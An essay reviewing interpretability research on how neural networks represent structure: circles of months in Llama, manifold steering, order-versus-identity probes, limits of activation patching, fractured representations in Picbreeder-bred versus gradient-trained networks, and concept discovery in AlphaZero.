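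It is also unclear whether the points between neighbouring days or months on these circles mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late" on a Monday moves the activation slightly towards Tuesday, as if the weekday circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The circle may therefore be closer to a set of labels in calendar order than to a scale on which every position has a meaning, though such labels would be enough to look up a month's number.

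The usual test of whether a network uses a structure is to move an activation along it and check that the answer changes as expected. Llama's circle of months passes this test. A test at the input can show that later layers use the circle, but not what algorithm they apply to it. Finding that out requires intervening on the intermediate result, as Feucht and colleagues did.

Inferring the algorithm from the shape was safer in the small network, because nothing in the data arranged the numbers on a circle. Llama would probably have learned a circle of months from the seasonal patterns in text, regardless of how it adds.

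### How far the explanation goes

Feucht and colleagues studied one model, Llama, and one type of question, which requires counting forwards. They did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?", so Llama may use another method for those. Other models may also use different methods, even if they have the same circles.

The explanation is also incomplete at the step where the model makes most of its mistakes. Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama converts 14 to February but did not investigate how. It might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 2, 14 and 26 all correspond to February. The later circle of months could even have a role in the conversion, since the evidence against rotation is only about how the model adds.

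The step-by-step account is less complete for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues moved results between weekday questions and sums, the numbers made sense only if Monday counted as 5. When they steered the model, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The 28 shared neurons still matter here, since switching them off badly damages the model's weekday answers.

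Even with these gaps, people can follow the mechanism. Many people would also answer the question by adding 8 and 6 and then working out which month is number 14. They wouldn't add by combining positions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but each circle has a plain meaning. The first represents whether the sum is odd or even, the second its remainder after dividing by 5, and the third its last digit. The circle of months led researchers to expect a different method, but that method would not have been easier to understand.

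What researchers find in a network can depend heavily on which human concept they try first. When they analyzed small networks trained to multiply, using the wave patterns that explain modular addition, they found many frequencies and no clear structure. This suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the problem was the choice of waves. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of a single number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With seven hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

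## Moving activations along a curve to test whether the network uses it

Engels and colleagues moved activations around Llama's circle of months and showed that the model uses the circle to get the starting month, although it does the addition in base ten. The same test works for other curves. Researchers fit a curve to a network's activations, move an activation along it in small steps, and check whether the output passes through the values in between. For comparison, they also move the activation in a straight line between the same endpoints.

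### A car in a valley

Mountain car is a simulation in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. It can't climb the hill directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Goodfire trained a small network only to predict the next video frame, given the current frame and a random action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing).

In the network described by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, an encoder turns each picture of 128 by 128 pixels into 64 numbers. A recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier frames, combines these numbers with a code for the action. A decoder then produces the difference between the current frame and the next one. The network never receives the car's position as a number.

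To find the curve, the researchers recorded the encoder's activations over 100 simulated runs. They sorted the activations into 100 bins by the car's true position, averaged each bin, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. In a PCA plot, the activations lie roughly along a curve, with nearby car positions next to each other. The curve bends back on itself, so the activations for the car at the left wall are close to those for positions near the goal, at the other end of the track.

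The string is unsurprising. The picture changes almost smoothly as the car moves, so even an untrained encoder would probably place the positions along a curve, for the same reason that the hues came out in order in z0u's autoencoder. It is more interesting to see what happens when someone moves an activation along the curve.

Goodfire's researchers moved an activation from position −0.4, in the valley, to 0.4, on the right-hand hill, in 20 steps. When they followed the curve, the frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line, the car blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the end. They also found straight paths that crossed another part of the curve, which made the car jump to the position represented there.

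This is the clearest illustration of the idea in a simple visual network, but the frames are weaker evidence than they look. According to the caption of the interactive version, also by Goodfire, each displayed frame blends the real frames for the 20 nearest activations. The car looks sharp at points on the curve because the nearest activations there come from about the right position, and it looks blurry far from the curve, where they may come from several positions. The frames would look the same even if the rest of the network didn't use the curve.

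The paper describes its own frames as decoded, but it's unclear how the decoder could have produced them. The decoder outputs only the change from one frame to the next, and the car moves at most 0.07 between frames, so training would not have taught the decoder to erase a car at −0.4 and draw one at 0.4.

The numerical results have a similar problem. Distances along the activation curve correlate at 0.99 with distances between the network's "behaviours", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated these behaviours from the encoder's activations and not from predicted frames. For an activation v, they set

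probability of position b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5),

where μ_b is the point on the curve for position b. An activation on the curve therefore gets a distribution centred near its own position by definition. The experiment shows convincingly that the encoder arranges positions along a curve and that straight lines leave it. To show that the rest of the network uses the curve, the researchers would need to measure where the car appears in the network's own predictions after each intervention.

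### Days, months, letters and ages

The paper's main experiments avoid this problem because they measure a language model's actual output. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged the activations that had the same correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages, using a closed curve for days and months and an open one for letters and ages.

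They also fitted a curve to the outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that Llama gave to all the possible answers, with one extra category for unrelated words. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as

d(p, q) = √[½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²],

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The "shared geometry" in the paper's title means that distances along the activation curve are roughly proportional to distances along the output curve.

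In the steering test, the researchers replaced Llama's activation with each of 50 points on the way from one answer to another. At each point, they measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output curve, then added up the distances. A low total means the outputs resembled those Llama produces without intervention.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
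|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the departure was 2.8 times smaller along the curve than along straight paths. When the researchers steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Straight paths tended to skip the answers in between, and near the middle of these paths, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single answer.

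Much of this would happen even if the activations had no meaningful shape. Suppose the average activations for the letters were all equally far apart, and Llama always gave the right letter with certainty. A curve drawn through these averages in alphabetical order would still pass through C, D and E in turn, so steering along it would produce those letters in that order. The distance along the curve between two letters would also be roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, for both activations and outputs, so the correlation would be close to 1. Because the researchers supplied the order for letters and ages, we can learn little about Llama from the 0.999 in those rows.

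A fairer comparison would test the curve against a chain of short straight lines, from C to D and from D to E. If the chain worked just as well, the benefit would come from passing through the intermediate answers, and the curvature would hardly matter. The comparison was also uneven because steering along the curve changed only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with averages. This difference may cause some of the damage on straight paths.

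The evidence is better for weekdays and months because the researchers took the order from the activations, using the angle of each average activation around the loop in the first two principal components. The outputs then followed calendar order, even though the researchers had not supplied it.

They also ran the test in reverse, which made it harder to pass. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would make Llama produce those outputs, starting the search from a straight line. Many activations might have worked, but the search found ones fairly close to the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the curve, the paths it found scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, while straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23. The match was weaker for ages, where the path it found scored 0.47 and the straight line scored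 0.24.

Another experiment used a structure that Llama could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5-by-5 grid, then gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words through it. The activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering in one direction across the sheet changed the column while mostly leaving the row alone, and steering in the other direction did the reverse. So steering can also work for structure that a model picks up from its prompt.

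All these experiments changed a representation of the output. Llama has already done the addition by layer 28, so moving activations along the circle of weekdays there shows how the remaining layers turn an activation into an answer, but not how Llama computed it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't manipulate intermediate steps, and that more abstract concepts, such as refusal or sycophancy, may not show their structure so directly in the output.

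### When does the curve matter?

Straight-line steering should work well where the curve is nearly straight. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, the path along the circle from January to February is only 1% longer than the straight line. From January to April it is 11% longer, and from January to July 57% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, uses the ratio of the curve's length to the straight line's to predict when following the curve will help. When the ratio was low, the two paths nearly coincided. Goodfire's *Concept geometry provides a blueprint for controlling neural network behavior* also acknowledges that straight-line steering succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line.

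The usual method for finding a curve needs labelled averages and someone to specify whether the sequence is cyclic, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They propose a method that learns the paths without either, and report that it reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks.

### A network that separates order from identity

Moving an activation along a whole curve changes every part of it that varies along the curve, so a successful intervention doesn't show which parts the network needed. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, separated these parts in a network small enough to analyse mathematically, whose task was to report the largest number so far in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 8, 5, 9, the correct outputs are 3, 8, 8, 9.

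The network received sequences of 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000. It learned a list of 128 numbers, Eᵢ, to represent each number i. A single attention layer then averaged the representations seen so far, giving most weight to those with the largest inner product with the current one. If the current number is q and the largest so far is m, the network therefore needs

E_q · E_m > E_q · E_k

for every smaller number k in the sequence. Finally, the network compared the average with another learned list, Uⱼ, for each possible answer j, and chose the answer with the largest inner product. It was right more than 99.9% of the time.

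The paper proves that the most efficient way to compare numbers by fixed margins is to put them all on a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. Then Eᵢ = aᵢp, where p is the direction of the ray and aᵢ grows with i. But the score for answer j is then aᵢ(p · Uⱼ), so the same j has the highest score for every i. The network could pick out the largest number but would always give the same answer.

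One more coordinate is enough to fix this. If Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and Uⱼ = (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²), the score for answer j is

2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

which is highest when j = i. So the network needs something beyond the ray in order to identify numbers, but it doesn't need a curve.

The trained network had a curve anyway. Its first principal component explained 70% of the variance and rose almost steadily with the number. This component, the order direction, accounted for nearly all the variation in the inner products that the network used to compare numbers. The remaining dimensions were curved and let the network tell one number from another.

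Hindupur, Fel and Ba tested this division by swapping parts of activations. Suppose the network receives 400 and, a few steps later, 550. The researchers replace part of the activation for 400 with the corresponding part for 700. If they swap only the order direction, the network should rank 400 as high as 700 and keep outputting 400 even after 550 arrives. If they instead swap everything else, it should output 700 at first but switch to 550 when that number arrives.

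| Part taken from 700 | Expected answer before 550 | Expected answer after 550 | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order direction | 400 | 400 | 40% of positions | under 1% |
| Everything else | 700 | 550 | under 3% | 92% of positions |
| Whole activation | 700 | 700 | almost all | almost all |

The swaps were very selective, but they succeeded only 40% of the time. Most failures involved close competitors. The altered number usually received the highest attention score, but the network split its attention between the two numbers and the output followed the competitor. In another test, the researchers replaced a new maximum with a decoy that was 10 below the previous maximum, then gave the decoy the order component of the number it had replaced. The network output the decoy in 87% of cases, even though it wasn't the largest number.

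As a control, the researchers swapped activations along the second principal component and along 100 random directions. These swaps transferred neither order nor identity, but they moved the activation by only 2.2 and 1.1 on average, respectively, compared with 12.5 along the order direction. The control therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of a swap's direction from the effect of its size.

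Changing the architecture gives better evidence about why the order direction exists. When the researchers made attention depend on the distance between representations instead of their inner product, the first component no longer followed the order of the numbers, and its share of the variance fell from 70% to 2.7%. The network still got 96.3% of its answers right, by some other method. The direction therefore seems to come from the way the network compares numbers, not just from the numbers having an order.

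### Does an intervention have to respect the whole curve?

Hindupur, Fel and Ba contrast two views of such shapes. On the "crystal-like" view, the curve is a single object, and interventions have to follow its geometry. On the "clay-like" view, different operations can use different parts of the curve, so an intervention can flatten or replace one part without changing the rest. Wurgaft and colleagues lean towards the first view when they call geometry "the proper object for enabling principled control".

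The clay-like view could still be right even when moving activations along a whole curve works. In the running-maximum network, swapping the whole activation worked almost perfectly, even though comparison and identification used different parts of it. That swap alone would not have revealed the division. Partial swaps are more informative because they create combinations that aren't on the curve, such as the order of 700 with the identity of 400, and the network often handles these as the clay-like view predicts. But the network has only one attention layer, so, as its designers acknowledge, it can only show that such a division is possible.

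Some evidence of the same thing comes from a large language model. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The model's activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but changing the activation along a single straight direction was enough to influence the choice. One attention head copied the size of the first number to the position of the second. At that position, the two sizes lay along nearly perpendicular directions, forming a plane. Twelve neurons in the next stages did much of the comparison.

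The interventions changed which position Qwen treated as holding the larger number. When the researchers copied the information about 60 from the pair (60, 10) into the pair (3, 10), the model answered 3, not 60. This fits a mechanism that compares sizes separately from retrieving the number. However, the researchers claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them, since it might have other ways to make the comparison.

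Other tasks may use the whole curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a language model counts the characters in a line of text to decide when to break it, and found computations that transform a curve of character counts. Whether an intervention must keep activations on the curve may therefore depend on the task. A network can compare two numbers using only their order, which one direction can provide, but to name a number it must distinguish that number from all the others.

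### Why a good probe can point the wrong way

The running-maximum network also shows that a probe can predict a number accurately even when its direction is far from the one the network uses to compare numbers. A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the order direction was only 0.216, an angle of about 78 degrees.

A network with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose unit 1 contains the number x plus 4.5 times some irrelevant quantity n, and unit 2 contains only n. The best linear probe subtracts the irrelevant part:

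x = unit 1 − 4.5 × unit 2.

If the next layer reads only unit 1, it reads along the direction (1, 0), while the probe's direction is (1, −4.5). Their cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + 4.5²), or about 0.22. The probe reads x perfectly, but moving the activation along the probe's direction mostly changes unit 2, which the next layer doesn't use.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba didn't include the probe's direction among their controls, so their experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses directly in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They looked for directions representing truthfulness and sentiment. For each concept, they tested a range of directions given by

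w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is small, w corrects for this variation, as the probe in the two-unit example does. When λ is large, w approaches the simple difference Δμ.

All the directions were compared at the same side effect, measured by how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, so that no direction looked better only because it disturbed the model more. The best directions for steering were closer to the simple difference than the best ones for probing. The expected ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction to change, even when the concept is simple.

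### What a successful intervention proves

An intervention that changes the output as predicted shows that the rest of the network can respond to the change, but not that it responds this way on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This can easily happen even when the natural activations lie on a simple curve such as the unit circle. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the circle.

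Such departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The running-maximum network has few places where this could happen, because only attention and a simple readout follow the intervention. A deep language model has many more.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the danger by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions switched them on. They then ran distributed alignment search, which looks for swaps that produce the expected answers. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful swaps relied mainly on the hidden pathways, unless the researchers kept each affected neuron within its normal range.

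On the same task, successful interventions that used the hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than those that didn't. This weakens one argument for steering along a curve, since an activation near the curve can still produce the right answer through a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the search had to avoid the directions that normally mattered. Their test can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

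A further limit arises when researchers change only one place at a time. Suppose component A feeds component B, with outputs a and b. Changing A lets B recompute its output, say to b = ma + c. Changing B leaves A at its original value, a₀. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that neither experiment could detect the term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c),

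because one of the factors is always zero. Two explanations that differ by this term would fit all the results but could make different predictions when both components change. If the explanation can be any cubic formula in a and b, it has ten coefficients, and single changes can provide only seven independent constraints. With five components, they provide 16 constraints for 56 coefficients.

The remedy is to change both components together. Kadu and colleagues did this for two connected attention heads in GPT-2 that help the model work out which person a sentence refers to. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. For this pair, the results of changing one head at a time still held when both were changed, although the researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

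## Networks that draw the right picture with disordered internals

An intervention can show that a network uses a ring or a curve, but not how orderly the rest of the network is. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks small enough for a person to look at every unit. Both networks in a pair draw the same image, but people can follow the internals of only one. From these cases they proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to produce disorganised internals even when a network's output is right, and that large models may have the same problem.

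### Two networks, one skull

Each network draws a single image. For each pixel, it receives the x and y coordinates, the distance from the centre and a constant, and it outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and value. A 256-by-256-pixel image takes 65,536 runs of the network, which cover every input it was built for.

The same trick works for the network's hidden units. A researcher records one unit's activation at every pixel and colours the pixels accordingly, which gives a complete picture of what that unit does. Nobody can do this for a unit in a language model, because there are far too many possible inputs.

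The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and crossed the small networks that generated those images to make the next 15. Users could publish a result for others to continue from, and often had no particular target in mind. Kumar and colleagues studied the lineages that led to images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

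NEAT produces irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When the researchers randomised the skull network's weights and retrained it by gradient descent, the standard training method, training got stuck in all three attempts. They therefore rewrote the network in ordinary layers that compute exactly the same function. They trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, its skull looked identical to the original.

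The pictures of the hidden units differ greatly between the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its unit pictures are distinct, and the rest are copies that carry information forward. The trained network has many more distinct pictures, mostly lopsided patchworks with fine ripples, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

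Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the bred skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the trained networks usually distort the image and break its symmetry. Some weights in the trained apple change its size, but they also change the stem.

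### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

A representation is fractured if the network handles the same thing in several places when it could do so in one. It is entangled if things that ought to vary independently share parts of the network, so that changing one also changes the other, as with the apple and its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a unified factored representation.

A function with one input is enough to show fracture. Suppose a network has to output |x|, which is the same for x and −x. One solution has a unit that computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight w = 1. Another has two units, each of which replaces negative numbers with zero:

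output = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x), where a = b = 1.

Both networks give the correct output for every x. Raising w to 1.5 in the first makes the graph steeper on both sides, while raising a to 1.5 in the second makes it steeper only on the right. The first network stores the symmetry once, but the second is symmetric only because two separate weights happen to be equal.

This also suggests why the bred skull tolerates changes so well. If the horizontal position reaches the later layers mainly through a symmetric function, such as a bell curve centred on zero, changing a later weight can hardly break the image's symmetry.

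Braun and colleagues had already built networks that computed the right function while their activations formed pictures of elephants. They had to engineer those activations, whereas the disorder in the network trained to draw the skull came from ordinary training.

### Could the order be hidden?

The symmetry may be in combinations of units rather than in individual ones. In the example, neither max(0, x) nor max(0, −x) is symmetric, but their sum, |x|, is. If the values of x are spread evenly around zero, PCA on the two units recovers x and |x|, which would show a researcher the symmetry.

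Kumar and colleagues applied PCA to the network trained to draw the skull. The resulting pictures were slightly tidier, but still much less tidy than the bred network's. To avoid favouring the original units, they then changed groups of weights in random directions. The bred network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart.

The paper takes the second test as a sign that no change of viewpoint would reveal order, but the test doesn't support that conclusion. In the example, raising a and b together preserves the symmetry, but almost any random combination of changes breaks it, even though a viewpoint that reveals order exists. The PCA result is better evidence, although it covers only one of many possible viewpoints, as the paper acknowledges.

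Networks whose hidden units only replace negative values with zero also had disordered internals, so the mixture of sines, bell curves and other functions in the units doesn't explain the disorder either. Their unit pictures contained skull shapes overlaid with ripples, and the ripples cancelled out at the output.

### Was the tidy network selected for tidiness?

Picbreeder's users chose among mutated offspring without seeing inside the networks, so they couldn't select tidy ones directly. But a lineage would tend to continue if small random changes to its weights kept producing images that people found interesting, which is close to what the single-weight test measures. The bred skull came from many rounds of selection that favoured such networks, whereas gradient descent optimised only for the right pixels.

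The choice of targets also favoured the bred networks. The researchers picked three images out of thousands, and each was the output of a small, orderly network, so an orderly solution had to exist, whereas a photograph of a street may have none. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) call the earlier evidence for orderly networks limited because the Picbreeder images came from a process that people curated.

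Kumar and colleagues also selected the printed examples of weight changes. They say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set.

These objections don't refute the main result, that a network can give the right output for every input while its internals don't reflect an obvious regularity. A few examples are enough to prove this is possible. The objections do weaken the case against gradient descent in particular. A fairer comparison would be with another method that also had to reproduce a fixed image. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment of this kind, in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human guidance. Its networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may cause disorder whichever algorithm is used.

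They explain this by the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything resembled a skull, and later images built on it. But starting with simple material isn't enough by itself, since some of z0u's colour wheels crumpled when the network saw only six colours first.

### Do single-image networks say anything about large ones?

A network that draws one skull gains little from reusing anything. A language model learns from so much text that storing a general rule may take much less capacity than storing thousands of special cases. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually represents their shared symmetry.

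The paper's evidence about large models comes mostly from odd failures. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures suggest that the models had separate procedures for what should be one skill.

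GPT-4 later got the animals right. Kumar and colleagues reply that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may only have covered more cases with machinery that is still fractured. Either is possible, but if a failure counts as evidence for the hypothesis, a success must count at least slightly against it, because otherwise no behaviour could lower confidence in it.

Evidence from inside large models is mixed. Llama relies heavily on the same few neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, whereas a badly fractured model would have separate neurons for each. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which found that the model tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs, instead of a few general ones.

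### Tests in 2026

Do and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find orderly solutions if the network has a suitable shape. They trained a network, removed units whose pictures nearly duplicated those of other units in the same layer, retrained what was left, and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining pictures became clearer and more symmetric. Standard pruning to the same number of weights didn't have this effect. The best number of layers depended on the image.

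To measure order, the researchers slightly changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed the intended object, such as a skull. The score was the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while the new method scored above zero on all three. But a weight passes whenever the object stays recognisable, even if the weight controls nothing a person could name, so the score measures robustness more directly than meaning.

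Do and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why orderly solutions should be rare in wide networks. For a network with W units in each layer and L layers, and a task with P reusable parts, they argue that the orderly share of all good solutions is at most

W! / [(W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))].

With three or more layers, this limit shrinks quickly as the network widens. The paper mistakenly says the limit also approaches zero with two layers. With two layers and three parts, it rises from 0.56 for six units to 0.97 for a hundred. The paper also claims that a network of the ideal size has essentially only orderly solutions, but an upper limit can't establish that. The experiments support the paper's conclusion better than the theory does.

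One of its experiments addresses the hope that more data would bring order. When a single network had to draw three images, the same pruning method no longer produced orderly units. This is only a rough version of the test Kumar and colleagues proposed, because three different images may have less in common than three skulls would.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried changing the training objective instead. Two of the paper's authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the original study. They trained a small autoencoder alongside the main network. In one version, it had to compress each hidden unit's picture to two numbers and then rebuild it. The main network minimised

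task error + λ × the autoencoder's reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Regular pictures are easier to rebuild than ragged ones, so this pushes the main network towards regularity. The autoencoder learned only from the activations it already rebuilt best, to keep it from adapting to the ragged ones.

In the successful runs, the network that drew the butterfly had more symmetric units than one trained the ordinary way. Gradient descent can therefore reach more orderly internals. But the results depended on the random starting weights, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate. The researchers also judged by eye how orderly the internals were.

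They then asked whether regularity helps a network learn. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and counted the steps until the networks solved 99% of the other half. All the networks had weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The table shows the results for the version in which the autoencoder compressed a layer's attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each token.

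| Added to training | Median steps needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1 |
| Autoencoder with fixed random weights | 33,000 | 3.0 |
| Autoencoder that learns from everything | 41,000 | 2.4 |
| Autoencoder that learns only from what it rebuilds best | 13,000 | 7.5 |

An autoencoder with fixed random weights has learned nothing about regular structure, but it still made learning three times faster. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from forcing the attention weights into a simple form, whatever that form is. Selective learning increases the speedup by a further factor of about 2.5. The counts leave out the autoencoder's extra computation.

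Sheppard and colleagues accept that language models' curves for weekdays, colours and counting suggest good representations of those topics. They propose that models represent well-covered topics in a unified way, while their representations of rarer topics tend to stay fractured. If so, months and colours are a biased sample, because both are common in ordinary text.

### Finding the shapes that people already know

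Researchers look for a ring of hues because they know to expect one, but they don't know what shape to expect for contract law or sarcasm. They can easily dismiss a curve that matches no familiar concept as noise. Lists of recognisable shapes therefore leave out failed searches and structures that nobody could name.

Engels and colleagues reduced this bias by searching broadly through Mistral's sparse autoencoder directions, and they found only the days and months. That suggests such shapes are rare, unless the sparse autoencoder breaks them up. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders often do break them up.

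A sparse autoencoder builds each activation by adding a few directions from its dictionary, never subtracting any. If the months lie on a circle, three directions 120 degrees apart in the circle's plane are enough to reach every point, but most points need two of them at once. With twelve directions, one for each month, every month needs only one. Training penalises the number of directions used at once, not the size of the dictionary, so it can favour the twelve separate directions, none of which looks like part of a circle on its own.

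Bhalla and colleagues call this second solution tiling. They tested it on artificial data made by adding together known shapes in 128 dimensions. A dictionary of 512 directions recovered the shapes best when about four directions were active at once. When fewer were active, the shapes split into unrelated pieces, and when many more were active, redundant directions overlapped. On real language models, sparse autoencoders produced some directions specific to a small region and others spread widely.

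Labelling the directions one at a time can therefore miss the concept they share, as happened with Goodfire's curve of words that rhyme with "door". Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting single directions may even suggest a false meaning.

They propose grouping directions by whether the directions tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method recovered known shapes and revealed new ones. They also showed that grouping directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss shapes. Researchers may therefore be undercounting orderly structure because of their tools, while they exaggerate its share by publishing the cases they recognise.

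### How many neurons can people label?

Examining a network's neurons without looking for a particular shape is a more direct way to estimate how much of the network people can understand. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of the neuron "poles" it counts have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

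Cammarata attributes much of the earlier pessimism to poor tools and to flaws in older architectures. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentages for language models depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

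Even a figure of 100% would not rule out fracture. In the two-unit version of |x|, one unit has the clear label "x is positive" and the other "x is negative", but no unit represents the symmetry. A language model could likewise have one neuron for counting pencils and another for counting chickens. People could label both correctly and still not notice that the model had not learned counting as a single skill.

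Labels also depend on the text used to produce them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work on neurons but noted that the field's original aims included explaining and predicting harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may be wrong in those situations.

### Chess without human games

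DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test of whether a network forms human concepts without human examples, because it learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety and material balance, from the network's activations. They could read many of these concepts from the trained network and follow how the concepts developed during training.

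This is better evidence for shared concepts than a ring of colour words, because AlphaZero learned without human games or writing. But some of the concepts are easy to calculate from the board, much as hue is easy to calculate from RGB. Probes also don't show whether AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves. And because the researchers began with a list of human concepts, they could not find any outside it.

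In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for such unfamiliar concepts by searching for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker alternatives. They kept directions that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions.

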